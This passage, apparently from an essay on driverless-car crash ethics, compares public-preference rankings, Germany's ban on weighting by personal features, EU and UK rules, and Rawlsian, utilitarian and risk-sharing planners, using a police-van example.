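| 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

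At the higher speed, hitting the wall or the other vehicle would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruist profile hits the pedestrian to minimise harm to the passengers. The egoist profile hits the wall because the pedestrian would otherwise be severely hurt. At the lower speed, neither the wall nor the pedestrian collision counts as severe, so each profile protects the party it normally favours.

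The names are therefore a poor guide to what the cars do in the most dangerous cases, where the "altruist" runs over the young pedestrian and the "egoist" endangers its own passengers. People who voted for altruistic cars because of the name might be horrified by the result. Their approval wouldn't mean much unless they had seen what each profile does at different speeds.

The example ranking also departs from public opinion in two ways. It puts old pedestrians above other adult pedestrians, supposedly because Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. But in the Moral Machine's age scenarios, visitors spared an old man slightly less often than an ordinary adult. The ranking also puts a vehicle carrying one young and one old person above a car carrying one young person and two other adults, although saving more people was one of the strongest preferences in the survey.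 Converting survey results into ranks requires choices, and those choices can produce a ranking that contradicts the public preferences it is meant to represent.

### Which features a valence may include

Which features the software may consider can matter as much as how the public ranks them. Suppose the officer is the van's passenger, the bystander and the offender are on foot, and the van follows the threshold egoist profile. If the public ranks pedestrians above passengers but criminals below everyone, only the bystander outranks the officer. If the software may not consider criminality, the offender also outranks the officer, as a pedestrian.

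| Who outranks the officer | Severe means above 10% | Severe means above 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bystander only | Right | Left |
| Bystander and offender | Straight | Left |

With a 10% limit, removing one label changes the offender's chance of death from 30% to 8%. While the label remains, the van protects the officer however high the risk to the offender, because the limit applies only to people who outrank the passenger.

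Evans and colleagues recognise this difficulty and do not say which features a valence should include. They warn that ethical and legal principles may permit very few, and that the German commission's ban on distinctions by personal features seems to allow only categories such as cyclist and pedestrian. They think grouping road users by vulnerability might also be acceptable. They ask what designers should do if the public's preferences threaten civil or human rights, but do not answer.

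Their caution creates a problem for the theory. They note that more detailed categories let the car follow public opinion more closely, but a ban would remove age, sex and status from those categories. The public could then rank people by little more than their position on the road, and the Moral Machine's visitors had only a weak preference between passengers and pedestrians.

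## Forbidding distinctions by personal features

The German ban that limits Evans and colleagues' valences rests on the view that a machine may never weigh people by their personal features. On this view, public support for sparing the young, however widespread, can't make one person's life count for less than another's. Germany put this principle into its traffic law in 2021, and the European Union followed in 2022.

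### Guideline 9 of the German ethics commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts, including lawyers, philosophers and engineers, to draw up rules for driverless cars. Their chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the country's Constitutional Court. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 guidelines, and the ninth deals with accidents that a car cannot avoid. It has four parts:

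1. It strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, and gives age, gender, and physical or mental constitution in brackets.
2. It forbids offsetting victims against one another.
3. It accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
4. It forbids people who take part in creating traffic risks to sacrifice people who don't.

The commission's main reason is that each individual is "sacrosanct". Nobody has a duty to die for strangers, so a programmer may not impose one. In the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist, gives two examples. If a car must hit either a child or an older person, its software may not contain a rule such as "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame". If a child appears on a narrow road with a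 cliff on one side and a drop on the other, the programmer may not choose to send the driver over the edge. The car should brake as hard as it can.

The last two parts of the guideline conflict in the police van example. Suppose the officer is the passenger and the other two people are on foot. A program that reduces casualties would go left, but that shifts risk from the officer to the bystander, who has nothing to do with the van. Going right shifts risk to the offender. Only going straight avoids shifting risk to someone outside the van. The ban on personal features can't resolve the conflict, because neither rule depends on anyone's age, sex or health.

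### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

The commission drew on a case about hijacked planes. In 2003 a man in a hijacked light aircraft circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Two years later, with the attacks of 11 September 2001 also in mind, Germany passed a law letting its armed forces shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop the attack. Six people who often flew challenged the law.

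The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the provision down because the federal government had no power to use military weapons in this way and because the provision violated human dignity. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are helpless and can't escape. The court held that killing them to save people on the ground treats them as mere objects of the state's rescue operation.

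The court considered several defences of the law and rejected them all. It called the idea that passengers consent to this risk by boarding a "preposterous fiction". It rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it is left. Officials on the ground would also seldom know that the passengers were doomed, since a pilots' association had testified that the hijackers' aims would usually remain a matter of speculation until the end. The court denied that the passengers had become part of the weapon. It left open whether citizens might have to give their lives to save the state, because these attacks would not threaten its existence. The state must protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

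The court held, however, that shooting down a plane with only hijackers on board doesn't violate their dignity, because holding people responsible for their free choices treats them as persons. The hijackers created the need for force and could remove it at any time by turning away. The provision was still void in their case, but only because the federal government lacked the power to enact it. The ruling therefore doesn't forbid every distinction between people whose lives are at stake.

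### Why Lütge thinks cars are different

Lütge argues that a car may be programmed to reduce casualties even if the state may not kill a planeload of passengers to save a larger number of people. Lütge's reason is that the plane contains real people whom the state can identify, whereas a programmer writes a general rule without knowing who the victims will be. Lütge adds that the severity of harm matters, so a car shouldn't kill one person to avoid grazing several.

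The commission makes a similar point about vaccination. A compulsory vaccine will harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers the risk of infection for everyone. Similarly, before any accident, software that lowers every road user's risk is in the interest even of those it later kills. The commission adds the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

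Anonymity alone can't explain the difference, because the 2005 law was also a general rule. When parliament passed it, nobody knew which flight it might apply to, and an ordinary traveller might have thought it made her safer overall. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair has a better explanation. Shooting down an airliner makes the deaths of particular people almost certain, while a car's software usually compares probabilities of harm. If the van goes left, the bystander still has an 85% chance of surviving. Kirchmair points to a case in which Russian forces used gas to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre. The European Court of Human Rights found that using gas did not in itself violate the hostages' right to life, and the decisive point was that they had a real chance of survival. The comparison is imperfect, since the gas was also meant to rescue the hostages it endangered.

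The vaccination argument supports reducing casualties but not ranking people by age, because a 75-year-old knows in advance that a rule favoring the young will count against her.

Whether a rule benefits her, though, depends on what it is compared with. Suppose her yearly risk of dying in traffic is 10 in a million with human drivers, 3 in a million with cars that put the young first, and 2 in a million with cars that ignore age. Both kinds of car lower her risk, so a manufacturer could say that the young-first car was in her interest. To exclude that car, the commission's condition has to compare each rule with the best impartial alternative as well as with human driving. The words "in equal measure" do this, but read strictly they exclude nearly everything, because pedestrians and drivers will hardly ever gain exactly the same amount from new software.

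Lütge later helped write less guarded guidelines for the car industry. In *AI4People*, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) agree that driverless vehicles should be allowed to balance risks or estimated harm responsibly "at any time".

### The argument from dignity

The court's claim that the state would use the passengers as a means is the weaker part of its case, because their deaths contribute nothing to stopping the plane. The claim also applies poorly to cars. A car that hits an old man to spare a child doesn't use him as a means, since the child would be just as safe if he weren't there.

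The stronger argument is that people have equal standing. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that everyone has dignity regardless of their characteristics, physical or mental state, accomplishments or social status. If a state approves cars that rank people by age, it decides in advance that a 75-year-old will get less protection than a 25-year-old on every street, because of something she can't change. She didn't choose to get into the car, as a passenger does, and she can't make herself safe by behaving differently, as the hijackers could. The only justification left is that her life matters less, and a state that owes her equal respect can't use it.

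This version explains why the ban is absolute. A weight of 0.9 is milder than a weight of 0.1 but needs the same justification. It also explains why a popular vote doesn't help, since the majority would be voting on whether she has the standing that entitles her to a vote.

The best reply is that age differs from sex or ethnicity because most people pass through every stage of it. Under a permanent young-first rule, everyone would have extra protection early in life and less later on, so nobody would be treated worse over a whole life. More people might also live to be old. This is a real problem for the claim that the 75-year-old gets nothing in return. But anyone who is already old when the rule starts never had the extra protection, so the rule would be unfair to some people for decades. The reply also can't justify ranking by sex, or by a disability that someone has from birth. The argument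 from dignity is therefore somewhat weaker for age than for those features.

If the rule forbids considering how long people have left to live, a car is not allowed to favor a child over a man with a week to live, even if it somehow had information about his illness. Many people would find that hard to accept, although a real car would almost never have such information.

### What the German act requires

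The 2021 act began as a federal government bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), which parliament passed almost unchanged. It requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not give either life more weight based on personal features.

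Kirchmair points out that the act leaves much open. It adopts the first part of guideline 9 but omits the ban on offsetting victims, and it doesn't require cars to save the larger group either. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr then issued a decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). Under the decree, when lives are at stake both inside and outside a car, the car may not treat protecting the people outside as less important than protecting its occupants. This rules out putting occupants' safety first, which a Mercedes representative had said the company's cars would do. Manufacturers decide what these rules leave open.

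Three manufacturers could therefore sell the police vans that follow three different rules. The first minimises expected deaths and goes left. The second uses maximin and goes straight. The third gives priority to people on the pavement and, if only the bystander is standing there, goes right. None of these rules depends on anyone's personal features, and a resident who had read the act could not predict what any of the vans would do.

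Kirchmair thinks parliament should settle such questions, because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life and private companies have no authority to decide who lives. Software also needs more exact instructions than human drivers do, since a general duty to reduce harm leaves a programmer a great deal of freedom. The commission might object to exact rules, as its eighth guideline holds that nobody can standardise a true choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. That is a reason for lawmakers to be cautious, but without a law, engineers at car companies will make these choices when they write the software.

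The rule about occupants would be hard to enforce, because a single swerve to the left doesn't show whether the van's program unlawfully puts the officer inside first or lawfully minimises deaths. The rule is also one-sided, since it stops a car from putting its occupants first but not from putting them last.

Under the German government's bill, driverless vehicles built for the police, the army or the emergency services could depart from the technical requirements where their work made it strictly necessary. A police force could hardly use this exemption to add a rule that puts officers first. Police work may require a van to drive faster or leave its approved area, but it's hard to see why it would require ranking people once the brakes have failed. The force would also remain bound by the constitution, and the court's ruling applies more directly to a police van than to a private car,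 because the state itself would be endangering people.

The rules affect few vehicles so far. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes the situation as of 28 May 2026. Cars that need no driver may operate only in areas that the authorities have individually approved, though some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis in Germany that year. A government bill to amend the traffic act would, among other things, simplify the act's terms for less automated cars that still need a driver.

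### European and British rules

An expert group appointed by the European Commission took a different approach from the German one in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The group doubts that anyone can regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, and would instead judge the car by how it distributes risk over all its driving. Its behaviour in a crash may count as ethical if it follows from a continuous effort to improve safety and reduce inequality between categories of road user. Engineers have since built software on this idea.

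If a car's code used no personal features but the car still endangered cyclists far more than drivers, it would comply with the German ban but fail the European group's test of equality between road users. The advantage of the German ban is that manufacturers know what to leave out. The European recommendation covers unintended unfairness, but someone must decide how much inequality is too much.

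EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, forbids any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. It also forbids giving people outside the vehicle lower priority than those inside, but says that the vehicle's collision-avoidance strategy should take account of how vulnerable road users are. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, EU-wide approval of such vehicles was still limited in May 2026 to small series of up to 1,500.

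Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general safety standard and doesn't list any personal features that software must ignore. It requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make Britain's roads safer overall. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, and said it planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. A car could meet a standard of average safety while protecting some groups much less than others. The comparison with careful and competent drivers doesn't help much here, because it doesn't settle whom a driver should hit when a collision is unavoidable. Any protection against ranking people would therefore have to come from the statement itself or from other laws.

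### Police officers and offenders

Guideline 9 doesn't mention ethnicity or religion, but nobody would infer that a car may rank people by them. The features listed in brackets must therefore be examples, and the German act leaves them out. Whether the ban also covers distinctions based on being a police officer or an offender depends on the reason for the ban.

Being a police officer is arguably a personal feature, even though it is a job that someone chooses, does for eight hours a day and can resign from. The court's list includes accomplishments and social status, and a ranking of executives above homeless people is the kind of rule the ban ought to exclude. It would be strange if the ban excluded that rule but allowed one for police officers.

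A defender of ranking by role can reply that the police model ranks officers by their training and power to act, not by their worth. That reply works when officers are deciding who should enter a building, but not in the van, where the officer is a passenger with no control over the brakes. A rule that used his role there would rank him by status. This suggests that designers should treat a role as a forbidden feature unless it changes what the person can do about the danger or what risks they have agreed to take.

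"Offender" needs similar care. Ranking a man last for an old conviction unrelated to the brakes would be ranking him by who he is. If he cut the brake lines, the court's treatment of the hijackers only partly supports giving his claim less weight. The hijackers had created the danger and could still end it, but the saboteur can't end it once the van is rolling. Shooting down the plane also stops the attack, whereas hitting the saboteur only changes who gets hurt. His responsibility may still be a reason to shift risk to him, though a weaker one than the court accepted. That reason rests on his conduct, which the ban on personal features doesn't clearly cover.

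### Cyclists

"Cyclist" describes how someone is travelling. The same woman may cycle on Monday and drive on Tuesday, so a rule about cyclists doesn't rank her by a lasting trait. Bonnefon and colleagues accept such categories and think the law may require cars to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists. The aim is to give these people the same protection as road users inside vehicles. A car that leaves a cyclist more room corrects an inequality in protection and need not value her life more highly.

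The category would be harder to defend if a designer used it to give some people less weight, for example cyclists, because some of them ignore red lights. A careful cyclist would then be penalized for what others do. Some people also have little choice about how they travel. Children can't drive, many poor people can't afford a car, and a wheelchair is both a means of transport and a sign of disability. A rule that harms wheelchair users therefore harms disabled people, even if the software classifies them only by their means of transport.

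### Children

A car is clearly allowed to take more care near a child in ordinary driving. The German act forbids weighting by personal features only when the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, which isn't the case when it slows down beside a playground. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving also wants cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Children are more likely than adults to run into the road, so the extra care responds to a greater danger. It doesn't disadvantage adults on the same pavement and delays the passengers by only a few seconds.

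Suppose a car must hit either a child, who would have a 60% chance of dying, or an adult, who would have a 40% chance. A program that minimises expected deaths hits the adult. It passes the swap test, but it may have estimated those risks from the child's age or build. Read literally, guideline 9 also forbids this use of personal features, because it prohibits any distinction based on age or physical constitution.

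The literal reading would lead to more deaths. In a thousand such crashes, a car that always hit the adult would kill about 400 people, while a car that ignored the difference and chose at random would kill about 500. The literal reading also fits badly with Lütge's remark that severity matters and with the EU rule on vulnerability. A better reading would allow age to be used as evidence about risk, but not to give anyone's claim more or less weight. This reading would give more protection to frail old people as well as children, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors ranked the elderly low.

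Healthy adults would be worse off, since cars would repeatedly steer towards them, as they would towards the motorcyclist with the helmet. The argument about whole lives is more convincing here than it was for a young-first rule, because most healthy adults have been children and will one day be frail. The argument doesn't work for sex, because if women were more likely than men to die in the same collision, cars would keep steering towards men, who would not get the extra protection at any stage of their lives. Letting the car use only physical measurements, such as a person's height and whether they are inside a vehicle, wouldn't solve this, because height varies with age and sex, so the car would still treat those groups differently on average.

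## Sharing risk without regard to identity

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that impartiality determines which personal features a manufacturer should leave out of its software, but that a further rule is needed to select the manoeuvre. In their survey, the most attractive such rule was inaction, which would send the police van straight on even if that were the most dangerous way to go. The proposals in this section instead base the choice on how much risk each person should bear, whoever they are.

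### Two rules from behind a veil of ignorance

Suppose the people at risk had to agree on the van's rule before any of them learned who they were. Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. People behind the veil know general facts and the consequences of each option, but not their own age, sex, job, religion or anything else that distinguishes them from others. Everyone chooses out of self-interest, but no one can shape the rule to favour herself. In *Ethics for Robots*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2019) wonders whether there would be less police brutality if cities drew officers at random for one-year tours of duty, which would recreate a small part of the veil in practice.

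Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being each person. If *n* people face risks of death *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, her own chance of dying is the average risk, (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ)/*n*, so she wants the option with the lowest average. With a fixed number of people, that is also the option with the fewest expected deaths, so she would send the van left.

Rawls thought the veil should hide the odds as well. Someone choosing the van's rule would see that going left exposes people to risks of 2, 3 and 15%, but not how many people face each risk. The 15% risk might fall on one person or on nearly everyone. She can't calculate an average without those numbers, so Rawls expected her to make the worst position as good as possible. Under this rule, called maximin, the van goes straight on, where the highest risk is 8%.

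Harsanyi's and Rawls's rules both pass the swap test, but they differ on how much the people behind the veil may know. Leben illustrates this with six people and two ways of dividing a good. Either everyone gets 10 units, or one person gets 120 and the other five get nothing. Harsanyi's chooser takes the gamble because it averages 20 units per person rather than 10, while Rawls's chooser prefers the equal division.

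Leben sides with Rawls, arguing that if people behind the veil knew that one person in 50 was paralysed, they would treat paralysis as a 2% risk to themselves, and their interests would no longer fully coincide with that person's. He also argues from a game in which Sean and Ethan get 2 units each if they cooperate, but Sean gets 1,000 and Ethan gets nothing if Sean exploits him. Under a rule that maximises the total, Ethan should accept being exploited, and Leben thinks a moral theory fails if it ever recommends exploitation.

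That is a good reason to distrust totals when people are making a deal, but its relevance to a crash is less clear. The bystander and the offender in front of the van aren't cooperating, and neither would be exploiting the other by surviving.

### Leben's collision algorithm

Leben first turned maximin into a procedure for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest. For the van, the lowest probabilities are 92% for straight, 85% for left and 70% for right.

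The book also sketches how to estimate harm from the relative speed and angle of the collision and from whether the person is on foot, on a bicycle or in a vehicle. Leben would let the car use age and body size too, where its sensors can detect them, because they affect survival. He excludes social facts such as occupation, so the software would never receive the labels "officer" and "offender". He considers multiplying survival probabilities by the years of healthy life people have left, but hesitates because this comes close to weighing lives by social value. It would also give age a weight beyond its use as evidence about risk.

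Leben changed his rule for breaking ties. Suppose one manoeuvre gives three people survival chances of 10, 20 and 20%, and another gives them 10, 10 and 20%. The first is better for the second person and no worse for the others. Leben's earlier rule set aside every tied lowest value at once, which leaves only 20s on both sides, so the car would choose at random. The version in his book, called leximin, sets aside one tied value at a time, so the car would then compare 20 with 10 and take the first manoeuvre. The number of people therefore matters under leximin, but only when the losses are equally bad.

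Leben predicts that cars minimising total risk would have fewer collisions, while cars following a maximin rule might have fewer fatal ones. He proposes testing this with millions of simulated encounters.

### Keeling's objection and a counterexample

Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects the proposal. Survival is a good that everybody behind the veil wants, but it isn't obvious that a probability of survival is. If a probability of survival isn't such a good, the people behind the veil are choosing between gambles with their lives, and the ordinary principles for rational gambling apply. Keeling relies on one of these, the Archimedean property. If you prefer a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one, then a gamble between the good and bad outcomes is better than getting the middling one for certain, as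 long as the chance of the bad outcome is small enough.

Maximin violates this because it ranks gambles only by their worst result. In a hypothetical case, a car must either brake or swerve, and a cyclist and 49 bus passengers are at risk.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist's risk of death | Each bus passenger's risk | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Swerve | 51% | 1% | 1 |

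A car following maximin would brake, because the highest individual risk would then be 50% rather than 51%. Braking lowers the cyclist's risk by one percentage point but adds 24 expected deaths. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 50 people would face a 50% risk if the car brakes and a 2% risk if it swerves. She would have to be extremely cautious to prefer braking.

Leben can reply that she isn't entitled to know there are 49 passengers and only one cyclist. But the car has that information, and a rule that discards it would also brake if there were a thousand passengers. A more practical reply is that no car can estimate risks to the nearest percentage point. If the software rounded to the nearest 10%, the cyclist's two risks would tie, leximin would move on to the next person, and the car would swerve. Rounding solves the problem in this case, but not if the cyclist's risk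 from swerving is 60%.

A designer could also give extra weight to the worst-off without adopting maximin, by squaring each person's risk before adding. A percentage point then matters more for someone already in great danger. With risks measured in percentage points, the van's options score 192, 238 and 926, and it still goes straight. In the bus case, braking scores 125,000 and swerving 2,650, so the car swerves. The designer would have to defend squaring over some other curve, but any such curve avoids giving absolute priority to one person's tiny gain. Keeling's objection seems to me decisive against strict maximin, but it does not apply to this milder concern for the worst-off.

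### How the Munich planner works

Cars distribute risk long before a crash, each time they set their speed or leave a cyclist more or less room. Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked a representative sample of Germans how driverless cars should behave in ordinary traffic situations, and their preferences differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions. Geisslinger and colleagues, whose discount for responsible road users appeared earlier, designed their planner for such continuous choices about speed and distance.

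At each time step, the planner sorts its possible paths into four levels of validity. It calculates costs only for paths in the best available level and follows the one with the lowest cost until the next time step.

Risk is the probability of a collision, *p*, multiplied by the harm, *H*. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the uncertainty in its predictions gives *p*. For *H*, the planner uses a formula fitted to American crash records, which gives the probability of serious injury on a scale from 0 to 1. The main input is how abruptly the crash changes a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, this is

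Δ*v* = *m*_B/(*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*),

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between them. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. Harm is then

*H* = 1/(1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area)),

where the *c* values come from the crash data and the last one depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fit the formula separately for people inside vehicles and people outside them. They leave out age, sex and other personal features, and they don't try to settle whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

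A collision can be possible at several moments along a path, so the planner records the highest value of *p* × *H* for each person. A path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is no acceptable alternative, so a car behind cyclists has to stay there if overtaking would be too dangerous. Below this limit, the planner weighs risk against speed and comfort. When no valid path remains, it considers risk alone.

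Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the risk limit to public debate. Its effect would depend heavily on how risks add up over repeated encounters. Suppose the limit were a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury each time a car passes someone. A newspaper seller whom 200 cars pass each day could then face up to a 7% chance of serious injury in a year without any car exceeding the limit.

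### Three terms for sharing risk

Apart from responsibility, the risk part of the cost has three terms:

- Total risk: *B* = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ)/*n*, the average risk across all road users.
- Equality: *E* = the sum of |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over every pair of people, divided by the number of pairs.
- Worst harm: *M* = (the largest *H*)^*γ*, where *γ* is at least 1.

The planner multiplies each term by a weight and adds them. The first term is Harsanyi's rule. The third is meant to be Rawls's, but unlike Leben's version, it ignores how likely the harm is. In the van, every possible harm is death, so the third term is the same for all three options and can be left out. With equal weights on the other two terms, the totals are as follows, with small rounding differences.

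| Option | Total risk | Equality | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Left | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.153 |
| Right | 0.120 | 0.193 | 0.313 |

The van goes straight. It would go left only if equality had less than about 15% of the weight of total risk.

But equal weights can favour an option that is worse for everyone. Suppose going straight gave all three people a 15.2% risk instead of 8%. Its cost would be 0.152, slightly less than that of going left, so the van would still go straight, even though going left would reduce their risks to 2, 15 and 3%. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making things more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off. It happens because lowering the safest person's risk reduces the average but widens the gaps, and with equal weights the gaps count for more. The algebra shows that giving equality at most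 half the weight of total risk prevents this for any number of people. The van in the original example would still go straight.

The worst-harm term is weak in a different way because it ignores how likely each harm is. If one path has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash with harm 0.9 and another has a one-in-five chance of a crash with harm 0.5, nearly everyone would choose the first, but the term favours the second. Geisslinger and colleagues introduce *γ* because the term neglects these probabilities, which are usually low. Setting *γ* to 10 shrinks the two harms to about 0.35 and 0.001, which reduces the term's influence but still takes no account of probability. Applying maximin to risk, as Leben does, would avoid this problem.

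### What happened in 2,000 simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and they built others by hand to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which didn't consider risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users.

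Taking risk into account made everyone safer than under the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner shifted some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to its own car. This lowered their risk by more than it raised the car's, which increased only slightly. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because the same collision hurts them more.

The results for simulated crashes were less clear. Total harm to other road users followed the same pattern, but pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues blame inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. Either explanation may be right, but the crashes are a better test than the risk figures, which measure what the planner was built to reduce. The simulations therefore show that a planner can redistribute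 estimated risk, but it remains uncertain how many pedestrians it would save.

The simulations weighted all the principles equally, as an example. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the actual weights to social consensus, informed by user studies, and suggest that countries or even individual users might want different ones. A car that let its passenger set the equality weight to zero would still ignore identity in the narrow sense, but it would let one of the people at risk decide how risk is shared with the others.

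### Putting the passenger first

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to build a planner closer to the selfish one. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager in charge of driver-assistance systems, said that a car that can be sure of saving one person should "save the one in the car". The Daily Mail reported that Mercedes cars would run over a child. Leben points out that the opposite answer would have led to a headline about cars programmed to kill their owners.

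Von Hugo's argument is about certainty. A car that drives off a bridge to avoid a pedestrian will almost certainly kill its passenger, while the pedestrian might have jumped clear. This is a fair point about estimating risk, but an impartial rule already accounts for it by assigning a lower probability of death to a pedestrian who may jump clear. The argument doesn't justify favouring the passenger when the estimates are equally reliable.

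A second argument is that people won't use cars that might sacrifice them. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) tested this in six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, so most people wanted the car to take numbers into account rather than to be altruistic.

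People answered differently when asked what they would buy. In the third survey, people who imagined riding with a family member still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral on average. But on a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points between several algorithms. They gave the algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a rule for other people's cars, but only 33 as something to buy.

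This is a social dilemma, in which each person does better by opting out of an arrangement that would benefit everyone. Governments often solve such problems by making the arrangement compulsory, as with vaccination for schoolchildren. Respondents also disliked this solution. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could increase deaths overall by delaying the cars' adoption.

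Some invented figures show how strong that argument could be. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year in some country, passenger-first cars would cut this to 8,000, and impartial cars to 7,600. If a law requiring impartial cars delayed the switch by one year, 32,000 more people would die during the delay. The law would then save 400 lives a year, so it would take 80 years to offset those deaths. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, describes the premise that driverless cars will save many lives as widely agreed.

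The argument is weakest in its claim about delay. The respondents were answering in 2015 about cars that nobody could buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinion might change. The scenarios also presented death as certain, whereas a real buyer would be comparing two very small risks. Someone who takes a robotaxi doesn't buy the car and may never ask about its crash rules. The argument is also uncomfortable because it gives passengers extra protection on the grounds that they can refuse to buy the car, a form of pressure that pedestrians can't apply. Germany and the EU have already rejected this argument by forbidding cars to put their occupants first.

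### Letting passengers choose

Another proposal leaves the choice to the passenger. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) describes the "ethical knob" that Contissa and colleagues suggested, which has altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. A continuous version would let the passenger set the weight of her own life relative to other people's. The paper proposes a similar system in which the user picks from six ethical theories on the car's screen, within legal limits.

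If the officer is the van's passenger and the van minimises weighted risk, the knob has this effect:

| Weight on the officer's risk | Straight | Left | Right | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (altruistic) | 16 | 18 | 31 | Straight |
| 1 (impartial) | 24 | 20 | 36 | Left |
| 10 (egoistic) | 96 | 38 | 81 | Left |

The officer gains nothing here by turning the knob from 1 to 10, but the setting matters when the bystander is in more danger. At the impartial setting, the van stops going left once her risk there exceeds 19%, while at the egoistic setting it keeps going left until her risk reaches 58%. She could not tell which setting the van was using, and she has no knob of her own.

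Contissa and colleagues accept that the law would have to limit how much extra weight passengers may give themselves. Any limit above 1 still needs a justification. The passenger's situation counts against such a limit, because she usually has a seat belt, an airbag and a steel frame to protect her, and her journey creates the risk.

### The motorcyclist with the helmet

As Goodall's case of the two motorcyclists showed, a rule that ignores identity can still burden a group. Suppose a collision has a 50% chance of killing the rider without a helmet and a 35% chance of killing the rider with one. Hitting the helmeted rider gives the lowest total risk, the lowest maximum risk and the smallest gap in risk between the two, so planners based on Harsanyi's principle, Rawls's principle or equality would all steer the car into the rider who took more care.

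Leben separates two complaints. One is that riders would stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets, as Jesse Kirkpatrick warned in *Slate*. Leben calls this silly, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose a rider has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an ordinary crash, and a helmet lowers her risk of dying in it from 10% to 7%. The helmet then lowers her yearly risk of death by 3 in 100,000. Suppose she also has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of being one of two riders in a dilemma where the car must hit one of them, and it hits her because she is wearing a helmet. That raises her risk of death by about 4 in 100 million, so the helmet's benefit is roughly 750 times its harm.

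The other complaint is that the rule is unfair. Leben answers that words like "punish" and "target" imply an intention to harm, whereas the algorithm only prefers the outcome with the better minimum chance of survival. He adds that if people would choose leximin behind the veil, it is fair by definition. He is right that the algorithm doesn't punish anyone, but his second argument assumes what is in dispute. Careful riders can accept that nobody means them harm and still object that a policy repeatedly sends cars towards them because they paid for protection and put up with wearing it.

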